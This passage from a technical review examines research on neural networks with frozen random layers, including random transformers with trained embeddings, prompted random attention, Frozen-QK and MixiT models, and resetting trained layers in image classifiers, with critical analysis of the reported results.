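In the random models, the ten most variable single entries of the residual stream accounted for less than 5% of its variance on the algorithmic tasks. Training had therefore selected directions that mix many entries, unlike a mask, which selects a sparse part of the network.

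The figures support the claim that activity is concentrated, but after the last layer, fully trained models were even more concentrated in three of the four algorithmic tasks. Zhong and Andreas also state that random transformers were much more concentrated on the memorization task. That is true of the embeddings, but after the last layer the difference is only about one percentage point. Variance also doesn't show which directions the model needs, only where activity is large. Random layers tend to make different inputs alike, which alone could produce some of the concentration. A more direct test would be to delete all but the high-variance directions and measure the accuracy.

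Another experiment varied the number of dimensions the task required. Zhong and Andreas generated random three-layer transformers with widths from 4 to 128 as targets. They trained the tables of a different random transformer to reproduce each target's output probabilities on strings of 40 random tokens. The error was small for narrow targets but rose sharply as the target's width went from 12 to 16 to 32. Fully trained transformers imitated the wider targets much better.

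However, a target's width also affects how selective its attention is. To make the targets' outputs more varied, the researchers enlarged the query and key weights to the same size at every width. The spread of the attention scores then grows in proportion to the width, so it is 2.7 times as large at width 32 as at width 12. Some of the increase in error may occur because sharper attention is harder to imitate.

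### What the random layers contribute

Zhong and Andreas conclude that transformers have some algorithmic abilities before training and need only a suitable encoding of the inputs and outputs to use them. This conclusion would mean less if the encoding could do the missing computation itself, as the flexible functions that Sutter and colleagues added to random models could. An embedding table is far more limited, because it gives a token the same vector regardless of the other tokens.

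In modular addition, the embedding table can therefore place 150 and 100 on a circle but cannot add them. Without the frozen layers, the last position would contain only the second number, and no unembedding could recover the sum from it. The random attention and MLP layers combine the two numbers into nonlinear functions that the unembedding reads. The trained tables determine which of these many functions the model uses. One arrangement of the numbers works for every pair, including pairs absent from training.

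The frozen layers also combine the two integers in the memorization task, but the answers are random, so no arrangement of the integers makes the answers follow a pattern. The model has to learn each answer from the training examples, and it can store what it learns only in the trained embeddings and unembedding. It still needs the frozen layers to retrieve the answers.

A random transformer "contains" addition only in a limited sense. With different embedding tables, the same frozen layers can solve needle-in-a-haystack tasks or check parentheses. Gradient descent on labelled examples selects addition from among these functions, just as it selects a mask for a random network.

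### Prompts for an untrained attention layer

A prompt can steer a frozen transformer without changing its embedding table. A soft prompt is a list of real-valued vectors placed before the input. Earlier proofs that soft prompts can make a transformer approximate a broad class of functions used weights designed for the purpose, as *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out. Hsu and Lai (2026) proved a similar result for random weights in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*.

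Their transformer is a single attention head between a random embedding and a random output map. The input is a query point $x$ with $d$ coordinates, and the output is one number. The proof makes this head imitate the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which predicts an unknown value $f(x)$ from the known values $y_i$ at $n$ example points $x_i$:

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{\sum_i e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2}\,y_i}{\sum_i e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2}}$$

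This is a weighted average in which points nearer the query count more, and $h$ sets how quickly a point's weight falls with its distance from the query. Suppose the value is 1 at the point 0 and 3 at the point 1, and $h = 0.5$. For a query at 0.25, the weights are 0.88 and 0.32, and the prediction is 1.54.

Softmax attention is also a weighted average whose weights are exponentials of scores. To reproduce the estimator, we need one prompt vector $p_i$ for each example, with a score of $-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2$. Expanding the square gives

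$$-\frac{\|x\|^2}{2h^2} + \frac{x\cdot x_i}{h^2} - \frac{\|x_i\|^2}{2h^2}$$

The first term is the same for every example, so it cancels from the average. The rest is a linear function of $x$ plus a constant, and a frozen head's score for a fixed prompt vector has the same form. Each $p_i$ therefore has to satisfy $d + 2$ linear equations:

1. $d$ equations make the score depend on $x$ as $x\cdot x_i/h^2$.
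2. One equation sets the constant part of the score to $-\|x_i\|^2/2h^2 + \beta$.
3. One equation makes the prompt vector contribute $y_i$ to the output.

The constant $\beta$ suppresses the query position's attention to itself. Adding $\beta$ to every prompt vector's score multiplies the prompt vectors' weights by $e^\beta$, which makes the query's own weight negligible. With Gaussian weights and a width of at least $d + 2$, the equations have a solution with probability 1. At the width of 256 that Hsu and Lai used in most experiments, each prompt vector for three-dimensional points has 256 entries and must satisfy only five equations.

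The guarantee covers functions that do not change too abruptly, meaning that $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ differ by at most $L\|x-x'\|^\alpha$ for some constant $L$ and some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The inputs must lie on a bounded, smooth surface, and the example points and queries must be uniformly random points on it. The known values can include bounded noise with mean zero. If the surface has $m$ dimensions, the expected squared error falls as

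$$n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+m)}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. With $\alpha = 1$ on a two-dimensional surface, reducing the squared error tenfold takes a hundred times as many prompt vectors. On a ten-dimensional surface it takes a million times as many. In general, no method can learn faster from $n$ noisy examples, but a shorter prompt might still encode the same function. Hsu and Lai leave that question open. Their bound on the length of the prompt vectors also grows with $n$.

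In this construction, the prompt supplies the examples, and the softmax computes the exponentials and does the averaging. The random matrices only need to keep the equations solvable. The theorem therefore shows more about softmax attention than about any ability hidden in random weights. It does not cover MLPs, residual connections, normalization or additional layers.

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, adding more prompt vectors does not let a single-layer transformer memorize every dataset of input and output sequences. This is compatible with Hsu and Lai's result because their model only has to return one number for each query.

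Hsu and Lai tested the construction on a smooth function on a sphere. The calculated prompts gave almost exactly the same errors as the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. They also trained prompts by gradient descent on a model with random attention matrices but a simple fixed embedding and output. The error of these prompts fell slightly faster than that of the calculated ones as $n$ grew. When every part of the model was random, a good prompt still existed, but gradient descent found nothing useful. They attribute this to the random weights' standard deviation of 1, which makes the attention scores too large for gradient descent.

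### A random control for a pretrained model

Bektursun (2026), in *Borrowed Geometry*, compared frozen random layers with frozen pretrained ones. The pretrained network was a block of six layers from Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight language model from Google. The random network had six layers of the same width and number of heads, but used GPT-2's design and initialization. The tasks were to copy a string of bits, add binary numbers, and predict a cellular automaton called Rule 90, in which each new bit shows whether exactly one of its two neighbours was 1. The table gives the percentage of wrong bits at length 30, where guessing gives 50%:

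| Task | Frozen random layers (two draws) | Frozen pretrained layers |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 28.3% and 30.8% | 18.1% |
| Binary addition | 38.0% and 37.9% | 20.9% |
| Rule 90 | 47.4% and 49.3% | 25.2% |

These percentages are not comparable with Zhong and Andreas's accuracies, because they partly measure how well each model handles strings longer than the training limit of 20. On Rule 90, though, the random layers also failed on lengths within the training range. At length 10, they got 42% and 46% of the bits wrong, while the pretrained layers made no errors.

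The trained parts also differed. In the Rule 90 comparison, both networks had about 6.1 million trained weights, in a linear encoder and decoder, an adapter and an external memory. This interface also rescaled its inputs to match the typical activity inside Gemma, which may have favoured the pretrained layers. It had no trained position vectors for these tasks, and without such vectors, Zhong and Andreas's random transformers reached only 48.5% on decimal addition.

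The pretrained layers did not always perform best either. A small LSTM got slightly fewer bits wrong on binary addition, and a transformer with 6.4 million weights, trained from scratch, did better at copying and at Rule 90 at length 30.

Bektursun also trained agents for simulated robots on top of frozen layers. On a task that involved moving two cubes, a single pretrained layer gave an average success rate of 60.2% over three runs, though one run collapsed to zero. A random layer of Gemma's design reached 0.9%. That design does not divide attention scores by the square root of the head's dimension, so with random weights each head attends almost entirely to one position. A random GPT-2-style layer avoids this problem but also failed in its only run. The gap between random and pretrained layers was much smaller on another manipulation task, where the random Gemma layer succeeded 86.9% of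 the time and the pretrained one 97.3%.

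## Transformers with some parts left random

A random transformer can adapt only through the trained tables at its input and output. Other researchers have left smaller parts of a transformer random, such as one matrix in an attention head or every second layer, and trained the parts around them. The trained parts can then learn to use the random parts' output.

### A random matrix inside an induction head

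Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, worked out how an induction head can depend on a random matrix. When a text contains "a b", a first-layer head copies the "a" to the position of the "b". If "a" appears again, a second-layer head attends to the position that received the earlier "a" and predicts the "b" there.

The training sequences each have 256 characters from a set of 65, and mostly follow the letter-pair frequencies of Shakespeare. Each also has a few trigger characters. Within a sequence, the same character always follows a given trigger, but that character is chosen afresh for each sequence, so the model has to find it earlier in the sequence. From a trigger's second occurrence onwards, an ordinary two-layer transformer predicted the character after it with at least 95% accuracy, and a one-layer transformer with about 55%.

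Bietti and colleagues then simplified the two-layer model and trained only some of its matrices:

| Matrix | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Token embeddings, position vectors, unembedding | Random and frozen |
| First-layer value and output matrices | Random and frozen |
| Query matrices in both layers | Fixed to the identity |
| Key matrices in both layers | Trained |
| Second-layer value matrix | Random and frozen |
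| Second-layer output matrix | Trained |
| Feed-forward layer (a single matrix) | Trained |

The query matrices are fixed but not random. Attention scores depend only on the product of the query and key matrices, so the trained key matrix can perform the function of both. *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025) applies the same simplification to GPT-style models trained on about 29.5 billion tokens.

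If $e_k$ is the embedding of token $k$ and $R$ is the product of the first layer's output and value matrices, then the first-layer head adds $Re_b$ to the residual stream at the next position when it copies token $b$ there. This vector is about as long as $e_b$ but nearly perpendicular to it and to all the other embeddings, so later layers can distinguish "the previous token was $b$" from "this token is $b$".

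The second layer has to match the token at the latest position with its remapped version elsewhere. A suitable key matrix is a sum of outer products, one per token:

$$W_K = \sum_k e_k\,(Re_k)^\top$$

Each outer product turns the vector $Re_k$ back into $e_k$ and nearly ignores the other tokens' remapped vectors. If the latest token is $q$ and another position holds $Re_b$, the attention score is

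$$e_q^\top W_K R e_b = \sum_k (e_q\cdot e_k)(Re_k\cdot Re_b)$$

With 65 tokens and a width of 128, as in these experiments, the score averages about 1.5 for a match ($q=b$) and zero for a mismatch ($q \ne b$), with a standard deviation of about 0.31 for mismatches. In the matching case, the term for $k=q$ contributes about 1, and the other 64 terms average 1/128 each because $R$ roughly preserves inner products and the two factors tend to have the same sign. At a width of 1,024, the matching score would be 1.06 and the standard deviation for mismatches would be 0.08.

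A score of 1.5 is too small to dominate a softmax over 256 positions, but training can enlarge the whole key matrix. Making its weights ten times larger raises the matching score to 15 and the interference to about 3, so a typical matching position receives nearly all the attention. The stream also contains each position's own token and position vectors, which add more interference.

Now suppose we replace $R$ with a fresh draw $R'$ after training and leave $W_K$ alone. The matching score becomes

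$$\sum_k (e_q\cdot e_k)(Re_k\cdot R'e_q)$$

The vectors $Re_k$ and $R'e_q$ come from independent random matrices, so their inner products average zero. At width 128, matching and mismatching scores are now both random, with magnitudes of about 0.15, so the head can no longer attend to the right position. $R'$ has the same statistics as $R$ and would have worked just as well if it had been used from the start. Retraining the key matrix towards $\sum_k e_k(R'e_k)^\top$ would repair the circuit.

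The second layer uses its random value matrix in the same way. The trained output matrix can be a sum $\sum_k u_k(W_V e_k)^\top$, where $u_k$ is token $k$'s unembedding vector. This matrix converts the remapped version of the attended token into a prediction of that token.

### How training finds these matrices

Sums of outer products come naturally from gradient descent. For a matrix placed between fixed input vectors $e_i$ and fixed output vectors $u_j$, each example's gradient is a weighted sum of outer products $u_je_i^\top$. The weights are the differences between the predicted and correct probabilities. After any number of steps, the matrix therefore has the form

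$$W = \alpha_0W_0 + \sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\,u_je_i^\top$$

Here $W_0$ is its random initial value, and $\alpha_0$ is 1 unless weight decay shrinks it. The $W_0$ term adds only interference, typically about $1/\sqrt d$ for one pair of vectors, or 0.09 at width 128. The trained network can therefore contain two random matrices with similar statistics but very different roles. It needs $R$ to move information, while $W_0$ is just left over from initialization, in a matrix whose useful part came from training.

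Bietti and colleagues tested whether the real model learned these sums by feeding each input vector to a trained matrix and checking whether the result was closest to the intended output vector. They first trained the model only on the characters that follow triggers, without the feed-forward layer, and kept some matrices at their initial values for the first 300 steps.

The key matrices learned nothing until the second-layer output matrix had made progress. The output matrix could learn while both key matrices were still random, because attention was then almost uniform and the average over the sequence always included the correct character. Once all three matrices learned together, accuracy became nearly perfect. In a theoretical analysis of a simplified version with unlimited data and a large width, three gradient steps produce the circuit, one for each matrix, starting with the output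 matrix and working backwards.

Bietti and colleagues also trained a more realistic version, with no parameters frozen, a nonlinear MLP and normalization. The same tests gave similar results, so the mechanism does not depend on freezing. But when each layer had four heads, the matching spread across several second-layer heads. Such a circuit would be harder to locate in a large model, where nobody knows in advance which matrix should recognize which vectors.

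### Reservoir Transformers

Shen, Baevski and colleagues had earlier frozen entire layers in *Reservoir Transformers* (2020). They alternated trained and frozen layers in the middle of the network and kept the bottom and top layers trained. In one seven-layer encoder, for example, they froze the second, fourth and sixth layers. The frozen weights were random orthogonal matrices.

They tried two main kinds of frozen layer: a complete transformer layer and a feed-forward layer without attention. The next table gives the best translation scores on validation data, averaged over three runs. The scores are in BLEU, which measures a translation's overlap with a human one on a scale from 0 to 100.

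| Task and encoder | Frozen layers | BLEU | Hours to best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English, 8 layers | None | 34.59 | 2.6 |
| | 2 complete layers | 34.80 | 2.5 |
| | 2 feed-forward layers | 34.56 | 2.2 |
| English to German, 24 layers | None | 24.69 | 17.6 |
| | 4 complete layers | 25.11 | 15.9 |
| | 4 feed-forward layers | 24.93 | 12.6 |

Freezing some layers therefore reduced quality little or not at all, and the feed-forward version cut training time by up to 28%. Part of that saving comes from leaving attention out of the frozen layers, which would reduce computation even if their weights were trained.

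The trained layers might have scored as well without the frozen ones, so these scores do not show that the frozen layers did useful work. A better comparison keeps the number of trained layers the same. For German to English, six trained layers scored 34.52, and adding two complete frozen layers raised this to 34.80. For English to German, twelve trained layers scored 24.46. Adding four complete frozen layers gave 24.50, and adding four frozen feed-forward layers gave 24.65. The random layers helped slightly, but most of the performance came from the trained ones. Shen and colleagues concluded that if a layer has attention, the attention should be learned, since frozen feed-forward layers often did better overall.

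The same pattern appeared in language modelling on enwik8, a collection of Wikipedia text. The partly frozen models predicted characters better at every depth except 64 layers, where the fully trained model did better. After pretraining and fine-tuning, partly frozen versions of RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, also did better than the ordinary versions at classifying the sentiment of film reviews and at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

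The RoBERTa experiments also show how trained layers adapt to random ones. Shen and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict properties of a sentence from each layer's output. In the partly frozen model, a classifier for sentence length was 74.6% accurate after the sixth layer, which was trained, 85.8% after the seventh, which was frozen, and 71.7% after the eighth, which was trained. In the ordinary model, accuracy after the same layers was 82.6%, 70.9% and 66.2%. Results for grammatical structure were similar.

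The frozen layer was never trained, so the information about sentence length must have come from the trained layers before it, in a form that the random layer made easier to read. High accuracy in this kind of test is therefore weak evidence that training shaped the layer itself.

Shen and colleagues also trained a small network to estimate gradients instead of sending them through the frozen layers. In the eight-layer translation model with two complete frozen layers, this cut the time for one pass through the data from 134 to 120 seconds, with a BLEU of 34.75. The fully trained model took 142 seconds. They described the experiment as preliminary.

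### Freezing attention or the MLPs

*Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, by Dong, Noci and colleagues, tests the parts of a layer separately. The models are small transformers of the Llama design, and everything outside the frozen part is trained:

- *Frozen-QK* freezes the query and key matrices in every layer, about an eighth of a layer's weights.
- *Frozen-MLP* freezes the MLP matrices, about three quarters of a layer's weights.
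- *MixiT* has no queries or keys. Each position receives a fixed random mixture of the others, whatever the tokens are.

The retrieval task is Zhong and Andreas's needle in a haystack, with up to 30 marker-value pairs. In the k-hop task, the model has to follow a chain of look-ups. The other tasks are arithmetic, balancing parentheses, deciding whether a Yelp review is positive, and predicting text from Wikipedia or educational web pages (Fineweb-edu). The first six rows give accuracy, and the last two give log perplexity (the average loss per token), where lower is better.

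| Task | All trained | Frozen-MLP | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 100% | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |
| k-hop | 99.99% | 99.89% | 96.73% | 48.58% |
| Decimal addition | 98.58% | not reported | 100% | 100% |
| Modular addition | 100% | not reported | 100% | 100% |
| Parenthesis balancing | 95.80% | not reported | 97.38% | 96.17% |
| Yelp reviews | 90.55% | not reported | 90.86% | 92.56% |
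| Wikipedia text | 2.78 | not reported | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Fineweb-edu | 3.05 | not reported | 3.16 | 4.08 |

The models differ most clearly on retrieval, which requires attending to a different position for each input, depending on where the marker occurred. MixiT cannot do this because its mixture is the same for every input. Frozen-QK can, and its attention maps show an induction head. It still performs somewhat worse than a fully trained model, and its accuracy falls sooner as the number of pairs grows.

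MixiT does well on the Yelp reviews, probably because the words in a review largely show whether it is positive, regardless of where they appear. The arithmetic problems have a fixed layout, so a fixed mixture can bring the relevant digits together and the trained MLPs can compute the answer from them. Using more random mixtures gives the MLPs more combinations of tokens to work with. In one comparison on parentheses, accuracy rose from 78% with four mixtures per layer to 92% with 256.

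On Fineweb-edu, the typical probability of the correct token was 10% lower with Frozen-QK than with full training, and 64% lower with MixiT. On the Wikipedia text, it was 25% lower with Frozen-QK. Dong and colleagues call Frozen-QK's performance competitive, which fits the Fineweb-edu result better than the Wikipedia one. Frozen-QK also processed 24% more training examples per second. The language models had 8 or 12 layers and read 256 tokens at a time, so the experiment could not show whether a model with frozen queries and keys can find information in long documents.

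### How attention changes when its matrices do not

A head's attention scores depend on its query and key matrices and on the vectors that enter it. Training can change these vectors even when both matrices are frozen. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the streams at two positions, their score is proportional to

$$x_i^\top B x_j, \qquad B = W_Q^\top W_K$$

In Frozen-QK, $B$ is random and fixed, but the embeddings, value matrices, output matrices and MLPs all help to determine $x_i$ and $x_j$.

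An induction head can therefore work the other way round from the one in Bietti and colleagues' model. There, a random matrix $R$ remapped each copied token, and a trained key matrix learned to recognize the result. With frozen queries and keys, training can adjust $R$ instead. The score between the latest token $q$ and a position holding $Re_b$ is $e_q^\top B R e_b$. If training makes $R$ proportional to $B^\top$, the score becomes proportional to

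$$(B^\top e_q)\cdot(B^\top e_b)$$

This is a squared length when $q=b$ and close to zero otherwise. Dong and colleagues used 256-dimensional heads for some of their retrieval experiments, and the interference there would be about 7% of the matching score. The calculation leaves out the rotation that these models apply to queries and keys to mark positions, and the trained networks may have found a different solution. It does show that matching can work with a random $B$ if another matrix can adapt to it.

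The first-layer head also has to attend to the previous position. Training could achieve this by giving all embeddings a shared component. After the rotation, that component's contribution to an attention score depends only on the distance between the two positions, so training could make it favour a distance of one.

Dong and colleagues also prove that Frozen-QK is expressive in principle. With frozen random queries and keys, one layer of attention and an MLP can approximate any continuous causal function on a bounded set of inputs to within any error tolerance. A causal function maps one sequence of vectors to another, where the output at each position depends only on the inputs up to that position. The proof treats each head as a random feature of the whole sequence and relies on earlier universality results for transformers and random features.

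The theorem does not give the number of heads required, which could be enormous, and it does not show that gradient descent will find the other weights. It also holds only if the input vectors or the attention scores carry information about position. Otherwise, swapping two earlier tokens would not change a single layer's output at the current position, so no number of heads could represent a function that depends on their order. The proof's formula omits positions, although the models in the experiments include them.

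Dong and colleagues argue that MixiT cannot be universal because its mixing is linear. The argument holds for the mixing step alone, but the trained MLPs are nonlinear, and MixiT solves modular addition perfectly. Its difficulty with retrieval is more likely practical. A fixed mixture combines all the pairs, and the MLP has to pick out the right one, which attention does much more efficiently.

### How much each model memorizes

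The memorization task is the one Zhong and Andreas used, with random answers for 262,144 pairs. Dong and colleagues compared small two-layer models of equal width:

| Model | Trained weights | Answers correct | Bits per trained weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trained | 790,400 | 100% | 2.98 |
| Frozen-QK | 724,352 | 69% | 2.25 |
| MixiT | 724,736 | 67% | 2.18 |
| Frozen-MLP | 394,880 | 19% | 1.13 |

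(The text of the paper assigns 1.13 bits to Frozen-QK, but the weights and accuracies in its own table confirm the figures here.)

Freezing the MLPs halves the number of trained weights and cuts the amount each remaining one stores by more than half, so the MLPs are the most important place for memorized answers. Random MLPs hurt retrieval much less. Frozen-MLP gets every retrieval answer right, because the answer is already in the input and attention only has to copy it.

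The queries and keys hold 8% of the weights, but freezing them loses 31% of the answers. Dong and colleagues take this as evidence that attention and MLPs work together on memorization. The real loss may be larger, because the fully trained model had memorized everything and might have had room for more. Frozen-QK barely beats MixiT, so attention that responds to the input adds little here unless the queries and keys are trained.

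### Why deep random transformers lose information

Random transformers get worse as they get deeper. On decimal addition, Dong and colleagues found that training only the tables gave 100% accuracy with 2 frozen layers, but 23.5% with 8 and 22.9% with 16. They attribute the drop to representation collapse, in which the vectors at different positions become more and more alike.

A simplified model shows how attention can cause this. Suppose 256 positions start with independent random vectors of length 1. With random queries and keys of the usual size, attention is almost uniform, so each layer adds roughly the same vector to every position. Let that vector be $Wa$, where $a$ is the average over the positions and $W$ is a random matrix that preserves length. Then the average changes from $a$ to

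$$a + Wa$$

while the difference between any two positions stays the same. Since $Wa$ is nearly perpendicular to $a$, the squared length of the average doubles with every layer. It starts at 1/256 because independent vectors mostly cancel. After 8 layers it is 1, and the cosine between two positions' vectors is about 0.5. After 16 layers the cosine is about 0.996. The differences are still there, but they have become tiny compared with what all positions share, and normalization then shrinks them further. The model leaves out normalization and the MLPs, which affect the speed of the collapse.

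MixiT avoids amplifying the shared part. If the columns of $h$ are the vectors at the different positions, its attention layer computes

$$W_V\,h\,(I + M - \bar M)$$

Here $M$ is a frozen random matrix, and each entry of $\bar M$ is the average of the corresponding column of $M$. The identity $I$ keeps each position's own vector. Subtracting the averages makes the random weights at each position sum to zero, so anything that all positions share cancels out of the random mixture. The random weights are small, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{nm}$ for width $n$ and sequence length $m$. At width 512, before multiplication by $W_V$, the mixture is about 4% as long as a typical position's own vector.

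Dong and colleagues prove that these layers remain stable at initialization when width and depth grow in proportion. In this limit, the matrix of inner products between positions follows a random process that does not collapse. The proof covers a stack of attention layers without MLPs. In their experiments, MixiT reached 100% on decimal addition with 2, 8 and 16 layers. They also measured the covariance between the final vectors of different tokens on Wikipedia text:

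| Layers | Random transformer | MixiT |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0022 | 0.0009 |
| 4 | 0.0145 | 0.0026 |
| 8 | 0.0208 | 0.0021 |
| 16 | 0.0195 | 0.0015 |
| 32 | 0.0544 | 0.0010 |

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the mixing, because MixiT also trains its MLPs and value matrices in every layer. These trained parts could undo a collapse that a random transformer cannot correct. Covariance also depends on the vectors' overall size, which may differ between the models. A cleaner test would freeze MixiT's other matrices too, or give the random transformer MixiT's mixing and train only its tables.

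Collapse, in which all positions become alike, explains the poor results of deep random transformers better than it explains subspace selection, Zhong and Andreas's finding that random transformers confine their activity to a few directions. Dong and colleagues offer collapse as an explanation for subspace selection, and activity does concentrate when all positions become alike. But Zhong and Andreas found the concentration in models with only two layers, where collapse is weakest, and in the trained embeddings, before any random layer had acted. After the last layer, fully trained models were often even more concentrated than random ones.

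### Time series

Forecasting models can also work with frozen layers. Singh and colleagues' *Frozen in Time* compares a model with three transformer layers, the middle one frozen, to PatchTST, a fully trained transformer that reads a time series in short segments. Their errors were nearly the same on four datasets of electrical transformer measurements and one of electricity use. The partly frozen model's squared error was about 4 to 5% higher on weather data and 5 to 10% higher on weekly influenza data.

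Freezing two of the model's five layers cut the number of trained weights from 1.1 million to 0.8 million and the time per epoch from 9.6 seconds to 7.4. The time saved was less than one might expect from the model's design, because the frozen layers still have to run forwards and gradients still have to pass through them.

Singh and colleagues also froze all five layers and trained only the prediction head. On one of the electricity transformer datasets, the squared error for 96-step forecasts was 0.378, compared with 0.376 after full training. For 720-step forecasts, it was 0.440, compared with 0.462. They conclude that random layers provide features rich enough for competitive forecasts.

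The short forecasts cannot support this conclusion, because DLinear, a simple linear model, had an error of 0.375 on the same task. A trained head that reads the input through the residual connections might do as well without any random features. The longer forecasts are better evidence, since DLinear's error there was 0.472. Even so, removing the frozen layers and retraining the head would measure the layers' contribution more directly.

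A version with a recurrent reservoir had an error of 0.371 at 96 steps, compared with 0.378 for the three-layer model with a frozen middle layer. The reservoir version used 512 past time steps as input instead of 336, which may explain the difference. Each epoch took three minutes because the reservoir must process the steps in order, but training needed only 3 epochs instead of 100.

### Tests in larger models

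Evidence from larger models is limited. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) describes an experiment with models of 0.6 billion parameters that freezes all four attention matrices after training on 100 billion tokens. The models then learn to handle longer texts by training on 8 billion tokens, with up to 256,000 tokens of context. Embeddings, MLPs and normalization scales continue to train, including the scales for queries and keys, so the attention patterns can still change. The experiment therefore tests whether trained attention matrices need further adjustment, not whether random ones would work.

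Bektursun's comparison with Gemma used random layers of width 5,376, far wider than those of Dong and colleagues. On the Rule 90 task, the random network's training loss never fell below the level of guessing in 50,000 steps. But those layers were entirely untrained, so the failure does not show whether a network of that width could solve the task if its value matrices and MLPs were trained while its queries and keys stayed frozen.

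## Resetting trained layers to their initial values or to new random ones

In all these experiments, researchers chose which weights to freeze before training began. Ordinary training updates every layer, but some layers may still work much as they did at the start. Zhang and colleagues looked for such layers in trained image classifiers. They reset one layer at a time, either to its initial values (re-initialization) or to new random ones (re-randomization), and measured the classifier's accuracy.

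### Layers that need their random values but not their training

One network trained to classify MNIST digits had three ReLU layers of 256 units each and a linear output layer. Resetting the first layer to its initial values severely reduced accuracy, while resetting any other single layer had little effect. Replacing any layer's weights with new random values reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing.

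Resetting the second layer to its initial weights $W_0$, for example, removes $\delta W$, the change made by training, but the network still works. Replacing $W_0$ with a new random draw from the same distribution breaks the network, because the other layers adapted to the original values during training.

The other layers can adapt in two ways. Later layers can learn what each random unit responds to, as a readout does. Earlier layers can learn to produce signals that the random weights turn into the right answer, much as trained embeddings do with a random transformer. The earlier layers must have adapted in the case of the output layer, because the network still worked after that layer was re-initialized and no layer comes after it.

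Zhang and colleagues call a layer "ambient" ("robust" in the 2022 journal version) if resetting it does little harm, and "critical" otherwise. The upper layers became more robust as the network got wider, though less so on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. In VGG networks, too, the critical layers were near the input. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a large network learning an easy task needs only a few of its layers trained.

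Upper layers can be robust to resets even in a network that has memorized some of its training images, so their robustness does not show that the network has learned only simple rules. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) applied the same kind of reset to networks trained on some mislabelled images, whose labels a network can only memorize. Returning the final layers to earlier values had little effect on predictions for these images either. The critical layers are also not always near the input. In the medical-image experiments of *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022), convolutional networks were sensitive to resets in their final layers.

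### Why many residual blocks survive a fresh draw

In residual networks, critical layers occurred throughout the network. Within each of a network's several stages, the pattern resembled that of a whole VGG network. Residual blocks that tolerated being reset to their initial values also tolerated being reset to new random ones, but the final linear layer tolerated only its initial values.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the skip connection explains the difference. A block computes $x + F(x)$, so if $F(x)$ is small, the next block receives almost the same input even when $F$ changes. If $F(x)$ is a tenth as long as $x$, deleting the block changes the signal by 10%. Replacing $F(x)$ with an unrelated vector of the same length changes it by about 14%, because the old and new vectors are roughly perpendicular. The final linear layer has no skip connection, so new random weights replace its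 entire output.

The number of expendable blocks depends on the task. On ImageNet, many blocks that were robust on CIFAR-10 became critical, especially in smaller networks such as ResNet-18.

Even expendable blocks affect individual outputs. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues swapped one block in each of four stages for random weights every time they ran the network, choosing from four stored draws per block. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 90.1% to 88.2%. But on images altered by a simple attack to cause mistakes, it rose from 8.5% to 69.1%, because the attacker could no longer predict the network's exact response. (A stronger attack still brought accuracy down to 5.6%.)

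### Random blocks that help and random blocks that do nothing

A reset after training cannot show whether a random block would be useful to a network that had trained around it. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained residual networks in which every block except the first in each stage was frozen at its initial values. They also trained networks without those blocks. The trained parts are the same size in both cases, so any difference comes from the random blocks. The table gives the test errors, along with the average error after re-initializing a single block in a normally trained network:

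| Dataset | Network | Fully trained | One block re-initialized | Blocks frozen | Blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 8.40% | 9.77% | 11.74% | 9.23% |
| | ResNet-101 | 8.53% | 8.87% | 9.21% | 9.23% |
| | ResNet-152 | 8.54% | 8.74% | 9.17% | 9.23% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 34.74% | 38.54% | 44.36% | 41.50% |
| | ResNet-101 | 32.78% | 33.84% | 36.03% | 41.50% |
| | ResNet-152 | 31.74% | 32.42% | 35.75% | 41.50% |

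The last column repeats because the three networks differ only in how many blocks follow the first one in each stage, so removing those blocks leaves the same small network.

On CIFAR-10, the random blocks in ResNet-101 had almost no effect on accuracy. Freezing them instead of removing them changed the error by 0.02 percentage points, or two of the 10,000 test images. On ImageNet, the same network's random blocks were useful. Removing them added 8.7 points to the error of the fully trained network, while freezing them added only 3.3. Keeping the untrained blocks therefore avoided more than 60% of the added error.

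Zhang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet classifiers need the random projections and nonlinearities of the frozen layers, but their ResNet-50 is an exception. Its error was almost 3 points higher with 12 random blocks than with those blocks removed. Freezing blocks was also worse than removing them for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Random blocks can help, make no difference or do harm, depending on the network and the task.

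These networks were trained without batch normalization or weight decay, and their accuracy was well below what the architectures can reach. With both, ResNet-101's error on ImageNet falls to 22.9%. Robust and critical layers still differed clearly when both were used, but the comparison of freezing and removal covers only the networks trained without either.

### Resetting several layers at once

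Layers that can each tolerate a reset alone usually cannot tolerate being reset together. In an MNIST network with five hidden layers, every layer above the first was robust on its own, but re-initializing all of them at once failed. Re-initializing every second layer worked much better. In ResNet-152 on CIFAR-10, resetting all the robust blocks together also failed, but resetting blocks in an alternating pattern allowed about half of the layers to be reset with much less damage.

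The small effects of resetting individual layers can add up. Suppose the right category leads the others by 10 points in the network's output, and each of eight resets reduces the lead by 2. Any single reset leaves a lead of 8, but all eight together would reduce it by 16 and change the answer. Knowing which layers are robust to being reset individually is therefore not enough to determine how much of the network's training we can discard.

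The timing matters a lot in ResNet-152. When its blocks were frozen from the start, the error was only 9.17%, because the trained parts could adapt to all the random blocks. In normal training, the same parts adapted to blocks that were also changing, and came to depend on the combined effect of those changes.

### Distance from initialization is a poor guide

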